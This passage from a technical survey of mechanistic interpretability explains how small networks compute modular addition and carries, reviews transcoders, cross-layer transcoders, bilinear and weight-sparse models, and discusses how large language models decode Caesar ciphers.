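| Replace 433 neurons with fitted polynomials in the sines and cosines of one circle each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP's activations that match the five circles | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
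| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove everything except the five circles' waves from the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Without the ten directions, the model does worse than a uniform guess among the 113 answers, which has a loss of 4.73. Keeping only the waves lowers the loss, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

The model first memorised the training pairs, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles' waves at earlier stages of training and found that the circuit for this method had grown gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on new pairs hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, and with enough training data the delay disappeared. McDougall's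 cipher model had weight decay too, but he could generate new texts freely, so it was less likely to memorise first.

### Which layer multiplies?

Attention can multiply, although a head with fixed weights is linear. Let s(a) and s(b) be the scores that a head gives to the two numbers from the equals sign, and v(a) and v(b) what it copies from them. If the scores are small and the head ignores the equals sign itself, its output is approximately

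(v(a) + v(b))/2 + (s(a) − s(b)) · (v(a) − v(b))/4

The first term is the plain average. The second contains s(a)v(b) and s(b)v(a), which are products of the kind the network needs. If s(a) is a small multiple of cos(wa) and v(a) is sin(wa), these add up to a multiple of sin(w(a + b)). The head also produces unwanted terms that depend on a alone or b alone.

Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads approximately compute products of this kind, while the other two only enlarge the embeddings. When they removed the path that carries attention's output around the MLP, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose to only 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. The logits therefore depend almost entirely on the MLP's output. They showed that the neurons' activations contain the right products, but not how the neurons work together to compute them.

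### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights are constant. Both add modulo 59. They call the method described above the clock, and argue that the second network can't use it because its attention can only average. Averaging two points on a circle gives

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

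½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint is therefore at the angle w(a + b)/2, half the angle the network needs, or in the opposite direction if cos(w(a − b)/2) is negative. Doubling the angle gives the direction w(a + b) in both cases, because opposite directions differ by half a turn, and twice half a turn is a full turn. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1, and doubling gives 2, which is 11 + 3 modulo 12.

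The MLP has to do the doubling. An absolute value takes two neurons, and two absolute values give a fair approximation of the doubled cosine:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. At 30 degrees, the left side is 0.37 and the right side is 0.5. The same formula turned by 45 degrees gives sin 2t, so eight neurons are enough for a rough version of one circle. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza, because the midpoints for each answer lie in a pair of opposite slices of the disc. Its logits are

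|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

and the clock's lack the first factor. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75 percent.

The first factor is also the pizza's weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Several circles help because different pairs are opposite on each. The constant-attention network got 32.8 percent of answers right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three. It also had three "accompanying" circles with twice the frequency, which contribute

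−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

This correction is largest when a and b are opposite on the original circle, exactly where the pizza algorithm fails. With all six circles, the network got every answer right. The accompanying circles need only an average and a linear readout, so attention can supply the correction without the MLP.

With a modulus of 26, a pizza network would need the correction from accompanying circles. Two inputs 13 apart are exactly opposite on every circle with an odd k, so those circles contribute nothing. Circles with an even k give the same score to any two answers 13 apart, so without the correction, the network would have a tie for these inputs between the right answer and the one 13 places away.

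### How much attention it takes

To find out when each method appears, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Here M holds the ordinary attention weights and every entry of J is 1. Attention is ordinary at α = 1, where the clock algorithm dominates, and constant at α = 0, where the pizza algorithm dominates. The change is sharp, and it happens at a higher α in wider networks. "The Clock and the Pizza" suggests that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, because an attention weight is a single number at any width.

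They classified networks by two measures. One compares how the logits respond to changes in the two embeddings, and the other measures how much the right answer's logit depends on the distance between a and b. They applied these measures only to networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34 percent of the one-layer transformers they trained and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the study doesn't explain how those networks add.

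Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that trained networks use the clock at all. They examined the MLP's inputs, including those in a clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. For one of that model's circles, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points filled a disc like the pizza's midpoints, whereas a true clock would have put them on the edge. Across hundreds of trained networks, with either ordinary or constant attention, the neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle. In networks with ordinary attention, only a few neurons received a noticeable product of waves, so the researchers describe attention as a weak nonlinearity.

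The two groups measured different things. The newer study also found clear differences between the architectures on the older measures, although neither measure distinguished them in every case. Ordinary attention therefore changes the network's behaviour. But if the MLP receives something close to a plain average in both architectures, it must do most of the multiplying in both.

### The MLP as a numerical integral

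The formula with eight neurons shows that an MLP could double an angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how hundreds of trained neurons do it. They studied networks with constant attention, 512 neurons and a modulus of 59. Most neurons work almost entirely with one circle, and each has an input phase φ. Apart from a factor for the midpoint's distance from the centre, such a neuron receives

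cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

and adds its activation times cos(wc + 2φ) to the logit for c. It is most active when the midpoint is at the angle −φ, and it favours the answer at the angle −2φ. In other words, each neuron votes for twice the angle it detects.

A single vote is crude, because the neuron is active for any midpoint within 90 degrees of its preferred direction. If neurons covered all directions evenly, however, the errors would cancel exactly:

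∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. A network with finitely many neurons approximates this integral with rectangles, one per neuron. The neuron's phase determines the height of its rectangle, and the size of its weights determines the width.

The eight-neuron formula approximates the same integral with eight rectangles. The right answer's logit would then vary between about 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the sum, when it should always be 0.667. In the main network that Yip and colleagues analysed, neighbouring phases on one circle are about 0.054 radians apart on average, which gives roughly 116 rectangles. The error was between 3 and 5 percent on the network's four circles.

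They measured this error by running every input, and also proved an upper limit on it from the weights alone. The curve under the integral has a slope of at most 2, so at any point, a rectangle's error is at most twice the distance from that point to the neuron's phase. Adding this up over all rectangles, with an allowance for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases, gave limits of 48 to 70 percent. These are below the 100 percent error of an MLP that always outputs zero, but they are loose, mainly because they ignore that errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. The proof covers only the absolute-value half of ReLU, since the other half is linear and adds nothing to the integral.

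The pattern is common but not universal. In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. The measured errors were below 10 percent on 295 of the 358 circles in those networks.

The logits of a network that uses the pizza method can fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, so logits alone are poor evidence of which method a network uses. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the clock formula fitted the logits with an R² of 0.98, against 0.86 for the pizza formula. They explain that most neurons also respond weakly to the circle with twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), the same correction that accompanying circles make. For the contribution from the absolute-value half of ReLU alone, the pizza formula had an R² of 0.99 and the clock formula 0.85.

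### Why training arrives at waves

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubled phases in a network that adds modulo 23 using 512 neurons and no attention. Together, the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies, and the phases at each frequency were spread almost evenly round the circle. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. He and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of training, that these frequencies compete within each neuron. The one that comes to dominate has the best combination of a large initial size and well-aligned input and output phases.

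*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that this competition need not leave a single frequency in a network with only one neuron, even though the network's weights still have Fourier structure. The other studies use networks with hundreds of neurons, so this result limits the theory more than it undermines their measurements. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) adds that the ability of Fourier features to solve the task doesn't explain why training finds them, and looks for the cause in the statistics of the training data.

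A network usually needs only a few circles. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed to give the right answer a reasonable lead over wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 26, their theorem implies that four randomly chosen circles have at least a 90 percent chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than a tenth of its own logit.

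They compare the method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number modulo 26 from its remainders on division by 2 and 13. For example, an even number that leaves a remainder of 5 on division by 13 must be 18. On the circle with k = 13, all even numbers share one point and all odd numbers share another. On a circle with an even k from 2 to 24, numbers share a point if they have the same remainder on division by 13. Trained networks don't need frequencies that match the factors of the modulus so exactly. Their neurons respond to groups of numbers that are close together on a circle, and combining several such groups leaves one answer. McCracken and colleagues found little difference between prime and composite moduli, so results for the primes 59 and 113 probably apply to 26 as well.

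The same circuit appears in networks that do more than a single addition. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a transformer trained on compositional arithmetic has a neuron in its second MLP whose input almost perfectly matches the wave that theory predicts for frequency 11. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized LLMs represent numbers as a helix, and proposed that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm.

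Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition circuit in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents each number on circles for its remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100, and separate groups of neurons do the addition on each circle. The circuit also handles days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Moving the result along all the circles at once changed the month the model named, but this required values many times larger than those the model normally produces. Goodfire calls its account incomplete.

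### Carrying without an MLP and with one

McDougall's September 2023 puzzle model also puts sums on a circle, although it has only attention layers. It adds numbers digit by digit, so each column is a sum modulo 10 plus a possible carry. Its first layer finds the carry with the ranking 0, 9, 1, 8 and so on, and stores it in its own direction in the residual stream. Other first-layer heads collect the sum. Some attend equally to both digits, while others follow the ranking in reverse, which picks out the digit the carry head leaves out. After the second layer, a single angle describes the residual stream. The ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle, and the model predicts the one closest to that angle.

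Averaging the two digits would give half the required angle, as in the pizza algorithm, and this model has no ReLU to double it. The products that come from varying attention weights could solve the problem. McDougall suspected that the model uses trigonometric identities but did not have time to check. He found the second-layer heads less important than two of the first-layer heads, and thought they mainly clean up the first layer's results and handle carries that run through several columns.

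Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a different division of labour in models that do have MLPs. These have two layers, with two heads and 128 neurons in each, and add numbers of up to three digits with perfect accuracy. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, one head matters most for deciding where a carry belongs, and the final MLP adds the 1. Setting the output of either part to zero produces opposite errors:

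| Digit of the answer | Accuracy without the deciding head | Accuracy without the final MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds, no carry needed | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Hundreds, carry needed | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Tens, no carry needed | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Tens, carry needed | 1.00 | 0.10 |

These are averages over six trained models, and every wrong digit in the table is off by exactly 1. Without the head, the models always carry when they need to, but often carry when they don't. Without the MLP, they usually leave out the carry. In one model, Kruthoff traced carrying to about 86 neurons. Removing them stopped all carrying and left other sums correct. The division between the head and the MLP is less clear in some models trained with other settings, where removing the whole MLP damaged every kind of sum.

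The September model carries without an MLP, so the task doesn't require one. Kruthoff's models use their MLP for carrying because training gave it that role.

### Why the cipher puzzle is a different problem

All these networks receive the numbers they have to add, but McDougall's cipher model receives neither the shift nor the original letters and has to infer the shift from the statistics of the text. It may still use waves, because frequency analysis is a circular correlation, which multiplies each wave in the ciphertext's letter frequencies by the matching wave for English. But the English waves are constants that the weights can store, so the whole calculation is linear and doesn't need the product of two changing inputs that the MLP computes in modular addition.

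Modular addition would arise in a network that had to write out the deciphered text. The network would subtract the inferred shift from each letter, and both would change from text to text. Modular addition could also arise in a shift solver that uses letter pairs. If two neighbouring ciphertext letters have the numbers i and j, then i + j equals the sum of the original letters plus twice the shift, modulo 26. Neurons like those in the pizza algorithm could compute the angle for i + j, and a later attention layer could average it over the text. This might take fewer neurons than detecting each pair separately. Using only the sum would leave shifts 13 apart tied, but neurons that read the two letters at different frequencies could break the tie.

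Nobody has reported such a circuit in a cipher solver, so it remains a hypothesis. Circles in the embedding wouldn't confirm it, because a narrow model that only counts letters should have them too. In a model with an MLP, better evidence would be neurons whose output phases follow from their input phases for the two letters, together with a drop in accuracy when a researcher removes those waves from the MLP's output alone.

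Training may also lead to something other than circles. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on problems in which the element each symbol stood for could change from sequence to sequence. Instead of placing symbols on circles, the models learned to copy answers from earlier examples, recognise the identity element, and eliminate impossible answers. The letters of a Caesar cipher also change meaning from text to text, but they all shift by the same amount and keep their order round the alphabet, so a circle is still a useful way to represent them.

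## Replacing an MLP with parts that can be read

Researchers could explain the MLPs in modular addition networks because they had a formula from trigonometry to look for. For most MLPs, nobody has such a formula. In those cases, researchers can train a more readable substitute for the layer or build the whole network from more readable parts. Either way, the parts they explain may not work like the original MLP.

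### Transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues give it the form

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

which is also the form of an ordinary MLP. But a transcoder has many more units, known as features, and its training keeps most of them inactive. Training minimises

|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ · Σ_i z_i

The first term is the error in imitating the layer's output. The second penalises the total activation, so the transcoder does best if only a few features are active on each input. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate imitation.

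Each feature has an encoder vector e (its row of W_enc), which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector d (its column of W_dec), which it adds to the residual stream. If transcoders replace the MLPs in two layers, feature i in the earlier layer contributes

z_i · (d_i · e_j)

to the input of feature j in the later layer, at the same position. Only z_i depends on the text. The dot product comes from the weights alone, so a researcher can calculate it for every pair of features without running the model. If the information passes through an attention head, the head's W_O W_V goes between the two vectors, and its attention weight multiplies the result.

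Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix shows which tokens activate it directly. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

Ordinary neurons have products like these too, and a transcoder still has a ReLU that we can't multiply through. But in a transcoder only a few features are active at once and many have a recognisable meaning, so the products connect things a person can name. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 randomly chosen features in one transcoder to be interpretable. In another test, they traced a feature's inputs to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. Without looking at the text that activated the feature, they guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They then checked the text and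 found that the guess was right.

A transcoder can imitate a layer's output without computing it the same way. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. The features that copy single neurons reached 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

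They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, the two in a pair shared only about 22,000, and nearly half of these were copies of neurons. A feature with a clear meaning may therefore be just one of many ways to divide up the inputs.

The features that copy neurons do seem to matter. Removing their contributions to the addition circuit in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. But their importance is also a reason to study the neurons themselves. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and corrected their output with a trained matrix, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with a transcoder.

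Better training can solve part of the problem. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds a "bridging loss" that helps later layers use the transcoders' output. Without it, the transcoders still reproduced the model's hidden states very accurately, but the model's predictions changed more, especially when transcoders replaced the last few layers. So a low reconstruction error is not enough to show that a substitute works properly inside the model.

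### Cross-layer transcoders and replacement models

Several layers of a language model often strengthen the same feature in turn, so separate transcoders find it again in each layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The substitute for the MLP output at layer ℓ is

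ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{m ≤ ℓ} W_dec^(m→ℓ) a_m

where a_m holds the activations of the features that read at layer m. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1.

Replacing every MLP with these features gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer language model had the same top prediction as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The test excluded prompts the original got wrong and easy ones, where it was more than 80 percent confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, still gives about 50 percent for full replacement.

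To study a single prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record three things:

- the attention weights of every head
- the divisors in layer normalisation
- the error y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ at every layer and position, which is the part of the MLP's output that the features miss

They then hold all three constant. Everything between one feature and the next is now linear, and the model's activations and logits match the original's exactly.

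This match doesn't measure the quality of the features, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match exactly, with the whole MLP output in the error terms. A more useful measure is the share of the influence on the answer that comes from the input tokens through features, rather than from error terms. For one example prompt, that share was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders.

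Error terms also have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals, almost everything the method found at the disguised words was error, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. Arora and colleagues avoid error terms by tracing circuits through the original neurons.

Holding the attention weights constant also leaves them unexplained, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The trace led from the answer "B" back to the text of option B. It didn't show why the model attended to that option rather than the others, a step in which the model must have used its knowledge of the date.

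The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong circuit. For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues use the penalty

λ · tanh(c · |d| · a)

where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant, and d joins its decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector. Suppose that a feature with an activation of 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. Then |d| is √2, or about 1.41. Two separate features, each writing to one layer, have lengths that add up to 2. While tanh is nearly linear, the single feature is therefore about 30 percent cheaper. If the second layer really builds on a result from the first, the transcoder can save by skipping that step and computing both outputs directly from the first layer's input.

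*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this in a small Boolean logic network whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from language models, where cross-layer and separate transcoders sometimes led to very different explanations of the same behaviour.

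Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original model, so they treat its circuits as hypotheses to test in the original. They found that the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Claims about neighbouring steps are therefore more reliable than claims about long chains of steps. These tests also kept the attention weights fixed, so they can't detect effects on where the model attends.

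### A test on a circuit known in advance

GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it. The task is a good test for cross-layer transcoders because its circuit depends heavily on MLPs and researchers already knew much of it.

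The transcoder in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* had 49,152 features in each of 12 layers, 589,824 in total, with an average of 79 active per token. Its token accuracy was 59 percent, which Goodfire considers consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues.

Goodfire chose features by their influence on the ten highest logits for the 1711 prompt. It then changed the starting year across about a hundred prompts and measured how each feature affected the logit of every possible ending. These are five of the features it found:

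| Starting years that activate it | Endings it promotes |
|---|---|
| Almost any | Above 12, especially above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low years |
| Odd years | Even years |

The method found features relevant to the task without guidance on where to search, and correctly traced the main flow of information from the "11" to the final position. The first feature in the table influenced the ending 18 most strongly. In ordinary text, it is most active around the later years in passages with many dates.

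However, this feature hardly compares the two years. It promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire had chosen the features on a prompt where the war began in 1711, and on that prompt a fixed preference for endings above 12 looks just like a comparison. The known neurons respond much more clearly to the starting year. Some features are so narrow that they resemble entries in a lookup table. The feature that promotes low years often works against the right answer, although it ranked 14th of 137 in influence.

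The feature for even years has no clear counterpart among the known neurons. It is also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests it represents opposites in general. The feature could be a real discovery or an artifact of the transcoder. Goodfire didn't report removing or strengthening any of these features, so their role in the original model is untested.

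Dunefsky and colleagues had earlier found a clearer pattern with a transcoder for just the layer 10 MLP. They chose the features whose activations varied most across 100 starting years. The top three responded to certain ranges of years and promoted the years that followed. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features did the task better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which promoted all years about equally, made the results much worse, and even the full transcoder didn't match the original layer.

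The clearer result may be due to the different kind of transcoder, or to choosing features using many prompts instead of one. Goodfire thinks using more prompts might remove some of its irrelevant features.

### Multiplication in place of ReLU

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, change the MLP itself. Each unit in their bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the input:

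g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. An output matrix then combines the units as usual. There is no threshold, so the layer has no separate linear regions. For any direction in the output, such as the logit for one answer, we can write the layer's contribution as

xᵀQx = Σ_ij Q_ij x_i x_j

The table Q shows how much each pair of inputs contributes, and the same table is valid for every input. Since Q_ij and Q_ji multiply the same pair, we can make the table symmetric and split it into eigenvectors v_m with eigenvalues λ_m:

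xᵀQx = Σ_m λ_m (v_m · x)²

For a single letter pair, let c be 1 if the current letter is k and p be 1 if the previous letter is w, with both 0 otherwise. The product is

c · p = ¼(c + p)² − ¼(c − p)²

This gives 1 − 0 = 1 if both letters are present and ¼ − ¼ = 0 if only one is. The pair therefore appears as one eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and one with a negative eigenvalue.

Pearce and colleagues used this method on handwritten digits, a task on which Anthropic's team had failed to explain ReLU networks. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two detect the lower part. Keeping just a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 percent. The patterns were clearest when the researchers added noise to the training images. Without the noise, some eigenvectors responded to stray pixels.

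They also trained a bilinear network on Casper's image puzzle, in which the label depends on whether an image resembles either a particular image of a 1 or its negative. One eigenvector was enough to do the task. The network squares the eigenvector's match with the image, so both the 1 and its negative get a high score. This let them read the rule from the weights without any data.

This did not explain Casper's original network, because the method doesn't work on its architecture. Pearce and colleagues propose using bilinear layers from the start of training instead, which seems to reduce performance only slightly. In their language models, bilinear layers reached the same loss as the usual kind for the same training time, and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. But a model with several bilinear layers would still be hard to read, because each layer multiplies products from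 the one before.

### Networks with few connections

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole transformer readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream.

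The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

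The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Its parts have only 41 connections to the whole network, so it may be possible to find the circuit without knowing the task.

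Another circuit is more like a cipher solver. It decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head, with nearly uniform attention, averages a signal for opening brackets over the text, and a second head applies a threshold without needing an MLP. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did start to close nested lists with too few brackets as they grew longer.

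Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and the model more capable. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

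A sparse model may also use different circuits from an ordinary one, so Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between their activations and those of an existing ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

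### What the methods would show on a cipher solver

Suppose a cipher solver has an MLP between its two attention layers, and the first attention layer copies the previous letter. If the MLP detects letter pairs, a transcoder might learn a feature for "wk". Its encoder vector should respond most to w as the previous letter and k as the current one. Tracing its decoder vector through the second attention layer to the logits should show that the feature favours shift 3 ("th") and, less strongly, shift 18 ("es").

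But finding such features would not prove that the MLP detects pairs. There are only 676 letter pairs, so a wide transcoder can give each its own feature and reproduce any function of the two letters. The penalty on total activation may even encourage this. Suppose the MLP only adds one vector for each letter, the two vectors are at right angles and have length 1, and decoder vectors must also have length 1. Reproducing the output takes a total activation of 2 with two single-letter features but 1.41 with one pair feature, so the penalty would favor pair features even though the MLP treats the letters separately. As a control, a researcher could train another transcoder on the MLP's best linear fit. If pair features appear there too, they are not evidence of pair detection.

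No single feature can detect "th" at every shift and nothing else. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature's input, before the threshold is applied, is a sum of separate contributions. A feature that is active for both "wk" and "xl" ("th" at shifts 3 and 4) must therefore also be active for "wl" or "xk".

A cross-layer transcoder treats the attention weights as fixed. This would lose little if the second layer attends uniformly, because its attention weights are then the same for all texts of the same length. But if the solver detects pairs through its attention scores, the method would miss the main step.

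A bilinear MLP would give a more complete answer. With uniform attention and no layer normalisation, each of the 26 shifts has its own 26 × 26 table of letter pairs, for a total of 17,576 entries. If the model uses pair frequencies, moving both letters one place along the alphabet and increasing the shift by one should leave the entry unchanged. For example, the entry for "wk" at shift 3 should equal the entry for "xl" at shift 4. A researcher could check this for every entry without running the model on any text.

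In a weight-sparse solver, a neuron for "wk" might need only two incoming weights, one for each letter. It would need many more outgoing weights, because a letter pair is evidence for or against each of the 26 shifts. Under a strict limit on nonzero weights, training might keep only the connections to the most likely shifts, or drop the pairs and use the weights for single-letter frequencies. The circuit would be easy to read, but a solver without the limit might still use pairs.

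## What is known about ciphers inside larger models

Models much larger than McDougall's can decode Caesar ciphers and break harder ones. Most studies of these models measure only how often the answers are right. Two studies read provisional answers out of a model's layers, and one traces part of the computation to particular attention heads.

### Common and rare shifts

People on internet forums hide spoilers and puzzle answers with a shift of 13, known as ROT-13, and cipher tutorials often use shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that these are the three most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text. They asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences at every shift from 1 to 25, giving it the shift and an example each time. It decoded 82 percent of the sentences correctly at shift 1, 76 percent at shift 3, 51 percent at shift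 13, and fewer than 3 percent at every other shift.

GPT-4 was evidently not applying one rule that works for any shift, since a rule that can count back three letters can also count back two. Shift ciphers are useful for testing this because the number of steps a shift takes is largely unrelated to how common it is online, as *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains. If only the counting mattered, accuracy would fall steadily as the shift grew. Frequency doesn't explain everything either, since shift 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better at shifts 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents from C4.

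Accuracy also depended on the message. At shift 13, it was 51 percent for ordinary sentences but 13 percent for sentences with improbable words in scrambled order, although the decoding rule is the same for both. Some wrong answers were fluent English. At shift 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It seems to have filled in what it couldn't decode with likely text.

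Later models do better, partly because they can write out intermediate steps. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded 36 percent of natural texts perfectly at shift 12 in the best of three settings, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B decoded none. In one example at shift 6, GPT-4o wrote out what each letter stood for and got the right answer, but in an encoding task it gave only the final text, which was wrong.

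In April 2026, Sweigart sent several chat models one ROT-13 message without naming the shift (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google decoded it, but a safety filter on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 stopped the chat. DeepSeek's written reasoning started with the guess that the cipher was ROT-13, then went through the message letter by letter. One message at the most common shift is weak evidence, and no known test covers the strongest models of late 2026 across all 25 shifts.

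### Asking a language model for the shift

McDougall's model only has to name the shift. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small language models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. They describe the log-probabilities that a model gives to the shifts, measured relative to one reference shift, as

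y_i = u + δ_i + noise

where u is the model's built-in preference among shifts and δ_i is the evidence in string i. Random strings contain no message, so they set δ_i to zero. Their estimate of u is then close to the average of y_i over all strings. A single random string can look more like English at one shift than at another, but this should cancel out over many strings.

All three models tested, from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, were biased toward some shifts, and the pattern differed between models. A model's bias might reflect how often certain numbers appeared in its training data in any context, so it needn't come from experience with ciphers. A strongly biased model needs more evidence from the text before it predicts an unusual shift. McDougall chose his shifts at random, so there is no obvious reason for his model to learn such a bias.

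### Byzantine musical notation as a shifted alphabet

Some models can also find an unknown shift without writing out any reasoning. The blog post *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) describes a test that adds the same offset to the Unicode number of every character in a message, without wrapping round after z. The model has to reply with only the decoded message. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could decode messages at small offsets, so it must have worked out the offset before producing its first word. Its success rate fell as the offset moved away from zero.

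However, decoding was nearly perfect at an offset of 118,784, which turns lowercase letters into symbols from Byzantine musical notation. The proposed explanation depends on how a tokenizer splits these symbols. In o200k, a public tokenizer, the symbol for letter number k (with a = 0) becomes three tokens:

43120, 223, 94 + k

The pattern holds for every letter except m. The first two tokens are always the same, so an attention head could ignore them, and the third identifies the letter. A model would then need only a fixed table of 26 entries, which a single matrix can store, and wouldn't have to infer a shift.

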